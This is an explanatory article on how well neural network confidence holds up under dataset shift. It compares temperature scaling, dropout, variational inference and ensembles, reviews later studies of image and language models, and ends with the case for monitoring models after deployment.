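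Nothing guarantees that such predictions are right 84% of the time. The usual training loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still lower this loss by raising the network's confidence. Late in one run on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less reliable and its loss on those images rose.

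Confidence can be even less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its logits change at a constant rate far from the training data, and the gap between the top two usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so a very strange input can get a more confident prediction than a familiar one.

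### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model is from this ideal. It sorts the $N$ predictions into $B$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

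$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \big|$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 with a confidence of 0.9 and 400 with a confidence of 0.6. On ordinary test data, it gets 85% of the first group and 55% of the second right. Its ECE is

$$0.6 \times |0.85 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.6| = 0.05$$

After a shift, the accuracies fall to 65% and 45% but the confidences stay the same:

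$$0.6 \times |0.65 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.45 - 0.6| = 0.21$$

A user who accepts only the predictions with 0.9 confidence expects 60 errors among the 600. The model makes 90 errors on the ordinary data and 210 after the shift.

ECE has some well-known weaknesses. The result depends on the choice of bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition left this choice ambiguous. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a bin. A useless model can also have a perfect score. If ten classes are equally common, a model that always gives each of them 10% has an ECE of zero.

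Ovadia and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, which compares all the probabilities with the correct answer:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Some papers divide the sum by the number of classes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.42, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both have expected scores of 0.50.

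The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose the model in the example chooses between two classes. Its predictions with 0.9 confidence have an average Brier score of 0.26 before the shift and 0.58 after it. Lowering their confidence to the correct value, 0.65, would reduce the score to about 0.46. The rest of the increase comes from lost accuracy, which better calibration can't restore.

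### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a form of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence after training. It leaves the weights unchanged and divides every logit by a single number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on held-out examples, then uses it for all new inputs.

With a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this correction cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%.

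Methods that correct a model's confidence using held-out examples assume that later data come from the same distribution. If a developer corrects the confidences in the worked example to 0.85 and 0.55, which exactly match the accuracies on ordinary data, the ECE on that data falls to zero, but it's still 0.16 after the shift.

### Averaging many predictions

The other methods use several versions of a network. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and they may give different answers for an unfamiliar input. Bayesian statistics recommends averaging over all of them:

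$$p(y|x, D) = \int p(y|x, w) \, p(w|D) \, dw$$

Here $w$ is a setting of the weights and $p(w|D)$ is its probability given the training data $D$. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout is one of the easiest methods to use. Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units in the network to zero for each training example, which makes the network depend less on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, instead leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and average the results. They prove that training with dropout is equivalent to an approximate form of Bayesian inference.

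Stochastic variational inference learns a range of values for each weight. In the version that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced, each weight has a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At each training step, the program draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve, sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, and calculates the loss. It then adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to reduce

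$$\mathcal{F} = \text{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, P(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln P(D|w)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the learned curves $q$ are from a starting assumption $P$, and discourages the program from making every $\sigma$ tiny. The second term favours weights that fit the training data. To make a prediction, the program draws several complete sets of weights and averages their answers.

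Deep ensembles are conceptually simpler. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several copies of a network separately and averages their probabilities. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the full training set in a different order. Older ensembles often train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

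Ovadia and colleagues also tested cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the network's last layer.

### The experiments

For each dataset, they trained the models in the usual way and then tested them on ordinary and altered data. Their ensembles had ten members.

| Data | Task | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Digits rotated or moved sideways |
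| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Recognise objects | 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths |
| 20 Newsgroups | Sort messages into ten topics | Messages on ten other topics |
| Criteo (37 million advertising records) | Predict whether a user will click | Random replacement of category values |
| Bacterial DNA | Identify ten classes of bacteria | DNA from 60 other classes |

The next table shows the ECE on the shifted images and advertising records. A quarter of the shifted versions of each dataset had an ECE above the upper quartile. The study has no full variational inference result for ImageNet.

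| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
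| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Good calibration on ordinary test data did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling gave low ECE on the original images and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. On the advertising records, temperature scaling did worse than no treatment.

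Ensembles did best on ImageNet by a wide margin. Even their upper quartile, 0.053, was below the median for temperature scaling. They also had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images.

Some methods compare differently with the untreated network on Brier score than on ECE. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the untreated network's median ECE, but its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754, compared with 0.733). Its probabilities were therefore less useful overall, even though its confidence matched its accuracy better. Ensembles had a better median Brier score than either, at 0.667. On the advertising records, the ensemble's ECE was no better than the untreated network's, but its median Brier score was the best of all the methods, at 0.366 compared with 0.385 for the untreated network. Dropout scored better than the ensemble only when more than 60% of the category values had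 been replaced at random.

The results for variational inference show the risk of relying on a small benchmark. On MNIST, it had the best Brier scores under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. But Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet and on the text network, and it performed poorly on the advertising records.

On the newsgroup messages, only ensembles consistently gave lower confidence on the new topics. Temperature scaling made little difference. The last-layer methods did worse than the untreated model, giving higher confidence to wrong answers, especially on text from an unrelated collection.

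Every method did poorly on the DNA data. When the test data mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were right less than 65% of the time, even for ensembles. This figure depends partly on the mix. The 60 new classes were not among the possible answers, so every prediction about them was wrong, and a test with fewer new bacteria would have given a higher figure. But a model whose confidence dropped on unfamiliar inputs would have kept those bacteria out of the high-confidence group.

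### Later tests of temperature scaling

More recent work has found similar problems on other data. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rose steadily with the strength of the corruption for every method tested, including a new one that did better than standard temperature scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the temperature of a satellite-image model on clear images, but this did not reduce the model's ECE under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

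The correction can also go in the wrong direction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two chest X-ray networks on one collection of images and applied them to X-rays from another hospital. Both networks were underconfident on the original collection, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence. A temperature of 0.75, for example, turns a confidence of 88% into 94%. On the new X-rays, ECE changed slightly and inconsistently, but confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases tested.

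### Why ensembles help

Suppose an ensemble averages the predictions of five networks that classify pictures as cows or camels, and each network is 90% confident in its own answer. On a familiar picture, all five choose the cow, so the average probability of a cow is also 90%. On an unfamiliar picture, three choose the cow and two choose the camel. The average probability of a cow is then 58%, so the ensemble is much less confident than any of its members.

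Averaging the predictions of several networks does little to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs unless the networks disagree on those inputs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured how much different versions of a network disagree. Networks that started from different random weights reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Versions created by dropout, or by adding random variation to the weights of one trained network, gave more similar predictions. When CIFAR-10 networks were tested on pictures of house numbers, the measure of disagreement was 0.384 for separately trained networks, compared with 0.034 to 0.155 for versions based on a single training run.

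Disagreement also has an exact relation to the Brier score. If $f_m$ is the list of probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all $M$ members, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{BS}(f_m) \; - \; \text{BS}(\bar{f}) \; = \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Var}_m\big[f_m^{(k)}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If the unfamiliar picture shows a cow, the five members' average Brier score is 0.66 and the ensemble's is 0.35, a difference of 0.31, which equals the variance. If the picture shows a camel, both scores are worse (0.98 and 0.67), but the difference is the same. Because variance is never negative, an ensemble's Brier score can't be worse than its members' average, whatever the shift.

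ECE has no such guarantee. Averaging usually lowers confidence, which helps overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident. On the mildest quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, dropout and temperature scaling both had lower ECE than the ensemble.

### How many members, and at what cost?

Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. This is because averaging $M$ independently trained networks removes, on average, a share $1 - 1/M$ of the part of the Brier score that comes from variation between training runs. Five networks remove 80% of that part and ten remove 90%, so five should give about 89% of the gain from ten.

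Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that, on ordinary ImageNet pictures, an ensemble of five networks gave 88% of the improvement in Brier score that an ensemble of ten did. The error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

An ensemble of five still needs five times the storage of a single network and five times the computation, both for training and for each prediction. The members can run in parallel, so with enough hardware users need not wait longer. Dropout needs only one stored network, but each extra pass takes as much computation as another ensemble member's prediction. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes for images, though the gains were small after about five. Variational inference needs a similar amount of computation and doubles the storage. Temperature scaling needs almost no extra computation, which helps explain why it is popular despite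 its weakness under shift.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in the untreated and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the larger versions were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

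Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on ordinary data. For example, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s had nearly the same Brier score as one much wider network, and the two tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same pictures.

They also plotted performance under shift against standard performance for ensembles and for large collections of single networks, including the 78 standard ImageNet models from the study by Taori and colleagues. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks in accuracy, Brier score and calibration error, so they had no effective robustness. The ensembles still did better under shift than their individual members.

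These findings are compatible, because doubling a network's filters doesn't necessarily make it as good as a ten-member ensemble. A single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary data can apparently match it on shifted data too. But a larger network can be worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues found when they increased depth and width. Training a few more copies of an existing network is a more predictable way to get the improvement.

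### Artificial shifts and real patients

The main limitation of the study by Ovadia and colleagues is that most of its shifts were synthetic. The newsgroup messages and bacterial DNA were real, but the new examples belonged to classes that weren't among the model's options, so it couldn't have answered correctly. The researchers had altered the data themselves in every test where a correct answer was still possible. Robustness to such alterations often doesn't predict robustness on new photographs well. Ensembles do seem to keep their advantage on natural shifts, where Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) still found them among the most effective methods in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

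Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà argue in *Trust Issues* (2020) that testing models on artificially corrupted data is not sufficient for medical use. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of hospital records. They left groups such as newborns, emergency admissions or people with thyroid disorders out of the training data, then checked whether the models were less certain about those patients than about familiar ones.

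Ulmer and colleagues tested methods including temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and several kinds of ensemble on two hospital datasets. In one dataset, uncertainty helped to identify newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, but none of the methods worked reliably for the other groups. When the researchers introduced obvious errors by multiplying a randomly chosen measurement by 10 to 10,000, most models became more certain. They explain this much as Hein and colleagues do: a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into open-ended regions, and its confidence stays high deep inside a region even if no training example was there. An ensemble widens the uncertain zone along the borders but leaves most of the interior unchanged.

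Recognising a new group is a different task from being well calibrated on it. If a model predicts deaths equally well for patients with thyroid disorders, its uncertainty needn't be higher for them. It should have been higher for emergency admissions, because the models predicted deaths clearly less well in this group, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. Yet the models' uncertainty was barely better than guessing at picking out these patients.

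## Are large pretrained models better calibrated under shift?

Ovadia and colleagues trained each of their networks on a single dataset, whereas many newer models are first pretrained on large, varied collections. Pretraining often improves accuracy under shift, and for image classifiers it usually makes confidence more reliable too, although some of the apparent improvement comes from models that are underconfident to begin with. Language models still tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and methods that correct this work less well on new tasks.

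### Newer image classifiers

Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, which suggested that accuracy was improving at the expense of calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that this trend had not continued. The newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened less under shift. Model size and the amount of pretraining explained only part of the difference, so the paper concluded that architecture was a major factor.

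Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three still newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones (ResNet-50, Swin and a Vision Transformer, or ViT). On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models were underconfident, whereas earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

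Under shift, the order reversed, and the newer models were better calibrated than the older ones. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On corrupted photographs, the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption got stronger, even though their accuracy also fell. Their ECE stayed fairly stable on ImageNet-A, where the older models became much worse calibrated. This comparison is biased against ResNet-50, since ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

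### Does a lower calibration error mean robustness?

Hekler and colleagues explain the falling ECE by noting that a model's confidence usually falls by less than its accuracy under shift. This worsens calibration in an overconfident model, whose confidence already exceeds its accuracy, but can improve it in an underconfident one.

ECE can fall for one model and rise for another even when their confidence responds equally badly to a shift. Suppose the shift lowers both models' accuracy by 10 percentage points and their average confidence by 4. If the first model was 9 points underconfident, it is now only 3 points underconfident, and its ECE falls from about 0.09 to 0.03. The second model, which started 3 points overconfident, is now 9 points overconfident, so its ECE rises from about 0.03 to 0.09.

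A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The rise in confidence relative to accuracy, 6 points for both models in the example, is a better measure. The newer models did better on this too. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence rose only slightly relative to accuracy in these models and rose more in the older ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts. The newer models thus seem to have some real robustness, as well as initial underconfidence that offsets part of the rise in confidence under shift. On ordinary data, this underconfidence means that a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would send more than it needs to.

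Temperature scaling removes the margin. On ordinary pictures, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. But suppose a model is underconfident by $u$, and a shift raises its confidence relative to accuracy by $d$. Without scaling, the gap after the shift is $|d-u|$. If scaling removes $u$ and leaves $d$ unchanged, the gap is $d$. Scaling then makes calibration under shift worse whenever

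$$d > \frac{u}{2}$$

In the example above, $u$ is 9 points and $d$ is 6, so scaling would leave a gap of 6 points instead of 3.

Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. The post-hoc methods also raised its ECE on ImageNetV2, a much milder shift. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and they improved ResNet-50 and the ViT on both datasets. After these corrections, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, so a developer who applies temperature scaling to a newer model may lose part of its advantage but probably not all of it.

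Minderer and colleagues found that models without convolutions were among the best calibrated on ordinary photographs, but Hekler and colleagues got a different result on medical images. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, retinal scans and pictures of skin lesions. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the other two on all four datasets. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin pictures, both the error rate and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every model.

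Hekler and colleagues infer that the stability on ImageNet came mainly from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from architecture. This is plausible, but the medical experiment changed the images, the number of classes and the final stage of training all at once. The six ImageNet models also differed in several ways, and the study did not separate the causes.

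### Natural shifts and the cost on ordinary data

Roschewitz and colleagues ran a broader test, with 420 models and eight image tasks. Their shifts include mammograms from other scanners, eye photographs from other countries, tissue slides with different staining, camera-trap pictures from new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from pretrained models such as CLIP.

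The pretrained models were better calibrated under shift with every calibration method tested. They also had clearly better Brier scores, which reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so a margin of underconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Size can't explain the gain either, because among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a pretrained ViT was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch.

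Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for single models was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out examples used for post-hoc calibration. They labelled each texture picture with equal probability for every class and used about one for every ten ordinary pictures. This improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets for models trained from scratch, including the medical datasets, whose images look nothing like textures. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

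Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, so it can't learn from the texture pictures which later inputs are unfamiliar. It can only lower confidence on everything. Suppose a two-class model is 88% confident on every picture, and is right on 88% of 1,000 ordinary held-out pictures. Its best temperature is 1. With 100 texture pictures added, each labelled half one class and half the other, the best confidence is

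$$\frac{880 + 50}{1100} \approx 84.5\%$$

which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.17. The model is now 3.5 points underconfident on ordinary pictures. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% and leaves its confidence unchanged, it is 4.5 points overconfident instead of 8.

The results fit this explanation. Five of the eight datasets showed a tradeoff between calibration on ordinary data and calibration under shift, most strikingly for the methods that used texture pictures.

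A similar tradeoff appeared when the researchers discouraged high confidence during training. One way to do this is label smoothing, which replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ was 0.05. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 0.955, so the model gains nothing from being more confident than that. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a second penalty on confident predictions. Among models trained from scratch and left without post-hoc calibration, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on two of them it halved the ECE of ordinary training. But it often made calibration worse on ordinary data, and once the researchers applied post-hoc calibration, no training loss was consistently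 better than the usual one.

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models with every calibration method, and ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models had the lowest calibration errors. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while scaling the average gave lower ECE on ordinary data for five of the datasets. Averaging well-calibrated members can leave the ensemble underconfident, which gives it a margin against overconfidence when the data change. This underconfidence may also explain why the texture pictures, which lower confidence further, often made ensembles worse.

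Pretraining on data from the target field doesn't necessarily improve calibration under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on general photographs. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, the groups had almost identical average ECE on clear images (0.023 and 0.024). Under moderately heavy simulated cloud, average ECE rose to 0.44 for the specialised networks and 0.25 for the general ones. The specialised networks' features changed less under corruption but lost just as much information about the task, and their confidence barely changed with how far an image's features had shifted.

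Ensembles did not prevent the decline in that study, probably because the five members shared a frozen network and differed only in a final linear layer, so their predictions could not differ much. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty directly, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

### Are language models overconfident?

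In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three signs of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words), the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one and poorly calibrated by another. They also reviewed the technical reports of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most public evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often test older models.

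Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for the probability that their answers were correct (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. This 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions. Most models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which they found easy, but overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%.

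Science and logic questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the correct probability for a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years:

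$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$, given the age already reached, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. The models were overconfident for the 1-year margin, with an average confidence of 34.2% compared with a true probability of 9.6%, and underconfident for the 20-year margin, at 80.5% compared with 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did.

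The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the other six. Across all the margins, their average confidence was 53.5% and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. For the other models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The reasoning models' stated confidence also had a 0.94 correlation with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. The models may have seen the life tables in training, so they might do worse on a subject with no such tables.

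Harder questions aren't necessarily a distribution shift, but they cause a similar practical problem. A developer who tests a model on easy questions may find it well calibrated or even underconfident. If users then ask harder questions, accuracy falls faster than confidence, as it does for image classifiers under shift.

### The effect of post-training

A base language model learns only to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used the token probabilities of all four answer options.

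Average ECE rose from 0.06 for the base models to 0.22 for the finished chat models, although accuracy improved by about 5 points. Most of the increase came from post-training itself. The chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant, added less than 0.03. The increase varied widely across models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama 3.1 model, while it rose from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

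Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented the same answers to models either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the answers presented as their own, depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

Post-training may damage calibration because most benchmarks, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Developers who train a model to do well on them therefore reward guessing. But the reasoning models that did well on the life-expectancy test had also been post-trained, so post-training doesn't have to ruin calibration.

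### Do calibration methods survive a new task or language?

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, made calibration part of post-training. They trained two reasoning models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after working on each one. The model tries a problem several times and receives two extra rewards for each attempt:

$$1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \hat{p})^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2$$

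Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that were correct, and $c$ is 1 if this attempt was correct and 0 otherwise. If six of eight attempts are correct, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 for all eight, while the target for the second is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other two.

They then tested the final confidence on new maths problems and on three kinds of question absent from this training: graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and hard factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives the ECE alongside that of models trained for correct answers but not for calibration.

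| Model | Training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7 billion parameters | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion parameters | Correct answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion parameters | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The benefit carried over to every new task, but calibration was usually much worse than on maths. The smaller model's ECE was about three times as high on GPQA and TriviaQA and ten times as high on SimpleQA. It answered only 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so its average confidence there was probably around 35%.

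A low ECE on a new task also doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues measured this separation using the AUC of the model's confidence. For the smaller model, the AUC was 0.81 on maths but 0.59 on GPQA, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The model had learned to be less confident about science questions in general, but its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

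Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, developed a way to calibrate a model's confidence without knowing the correct answers. They ask the model each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers agree. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but if the answers agree on 70% of the questions with similar token probabilities, then 70% is a reasonable confidence for a new answer with a similar token probability. The method works only to the extent that agreement tracks correctness, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

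They tested two versions, one that adjusts the token probabilities directly and one that first learns a new score from the model's internal features. They fitted each version on one dataset and tested it on another, and also fitted it on maths problems in some languages and tested it on problems in other languages. These are the average ECEs.

| Method | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, new dataset | Maths, new languages |
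|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Adjusted token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

Adjusting the token probabilities worked well when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, but it made calibration worse on a new maths dataset. The learned score degraded less, but its ECE on maths still doubled, making it barely better than the unadjusted probabilities. Both kept much of their benefit on question answering and in new languages.

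The method in the last row of the table gets around the problem by having the model answer each new question many times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. The ECE hardly changed between datasets because this method isn't fitted to earlier questions. Like an ensemble, it uses disagreement on the current question, but 100 answers per question would be too expensive for most uses.

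### How often do leading models guess?

For the strongest current models, the nearest available figures measure something slightly different from calibration under shift. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

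Some leading models now hallucinate less than before. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that Google model's gains on the firm's overall index to fewer hallucinations. A month later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top overall score on AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That score depends on both how much a model knows and how often it guesses wrongly, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model rarely guesses.

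The hallucination rate does not measure calibration. A model that answers every question with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and would be useless. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

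The hallucination rate also doesn't measure what share of the answers users receive will be wrong. A model that can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a rate of 50% will answer 20 of the other 40 wrongly and decline the rest, so a quarter of its 80 answers are wrong. If its users turn to a subject where it can correctly answer only 20 of 100 questions, the same rate produces 40 wrong answers out of 60, or two-thirds.

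## Why do these results call for monitoring after deployment?

Monitoring means measuring a model's inputs, outputs and errors while it is in use. The case for it rests on four claims:

1. The data a model receives in use differ from its training data and keep changing.
2. Known training methods do not reliably prevent the resulting loss of accuracy.
3. Tests made before deployment do not show how large the loss will be under a new shift.
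4. The model's own confidence may not reveal the loss.

If all four are true, the people who run a model can only learn how well it works by measuring its errors in use. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much harm an error does. An app that names trees may need only a button for complaints, while a hospital needs much more monitoring.

### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

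Accuracy fell at new hospitals, with new cameras and in new countries, which is very strong evidence that data differ between places. There is less evidence that data keep changing, because most benchmarks compare two fixed collections. Some changes over time are also harmless, as with the shopfront photographs from a different year.

The claim about training methods is well supported for algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset. Exceptions include more varied training data, augmentations that resemble the shift, and group DRO with labelled groups. But each works only if the developer roughly predicts the shift, and confirming that prediction requires data from deployment.

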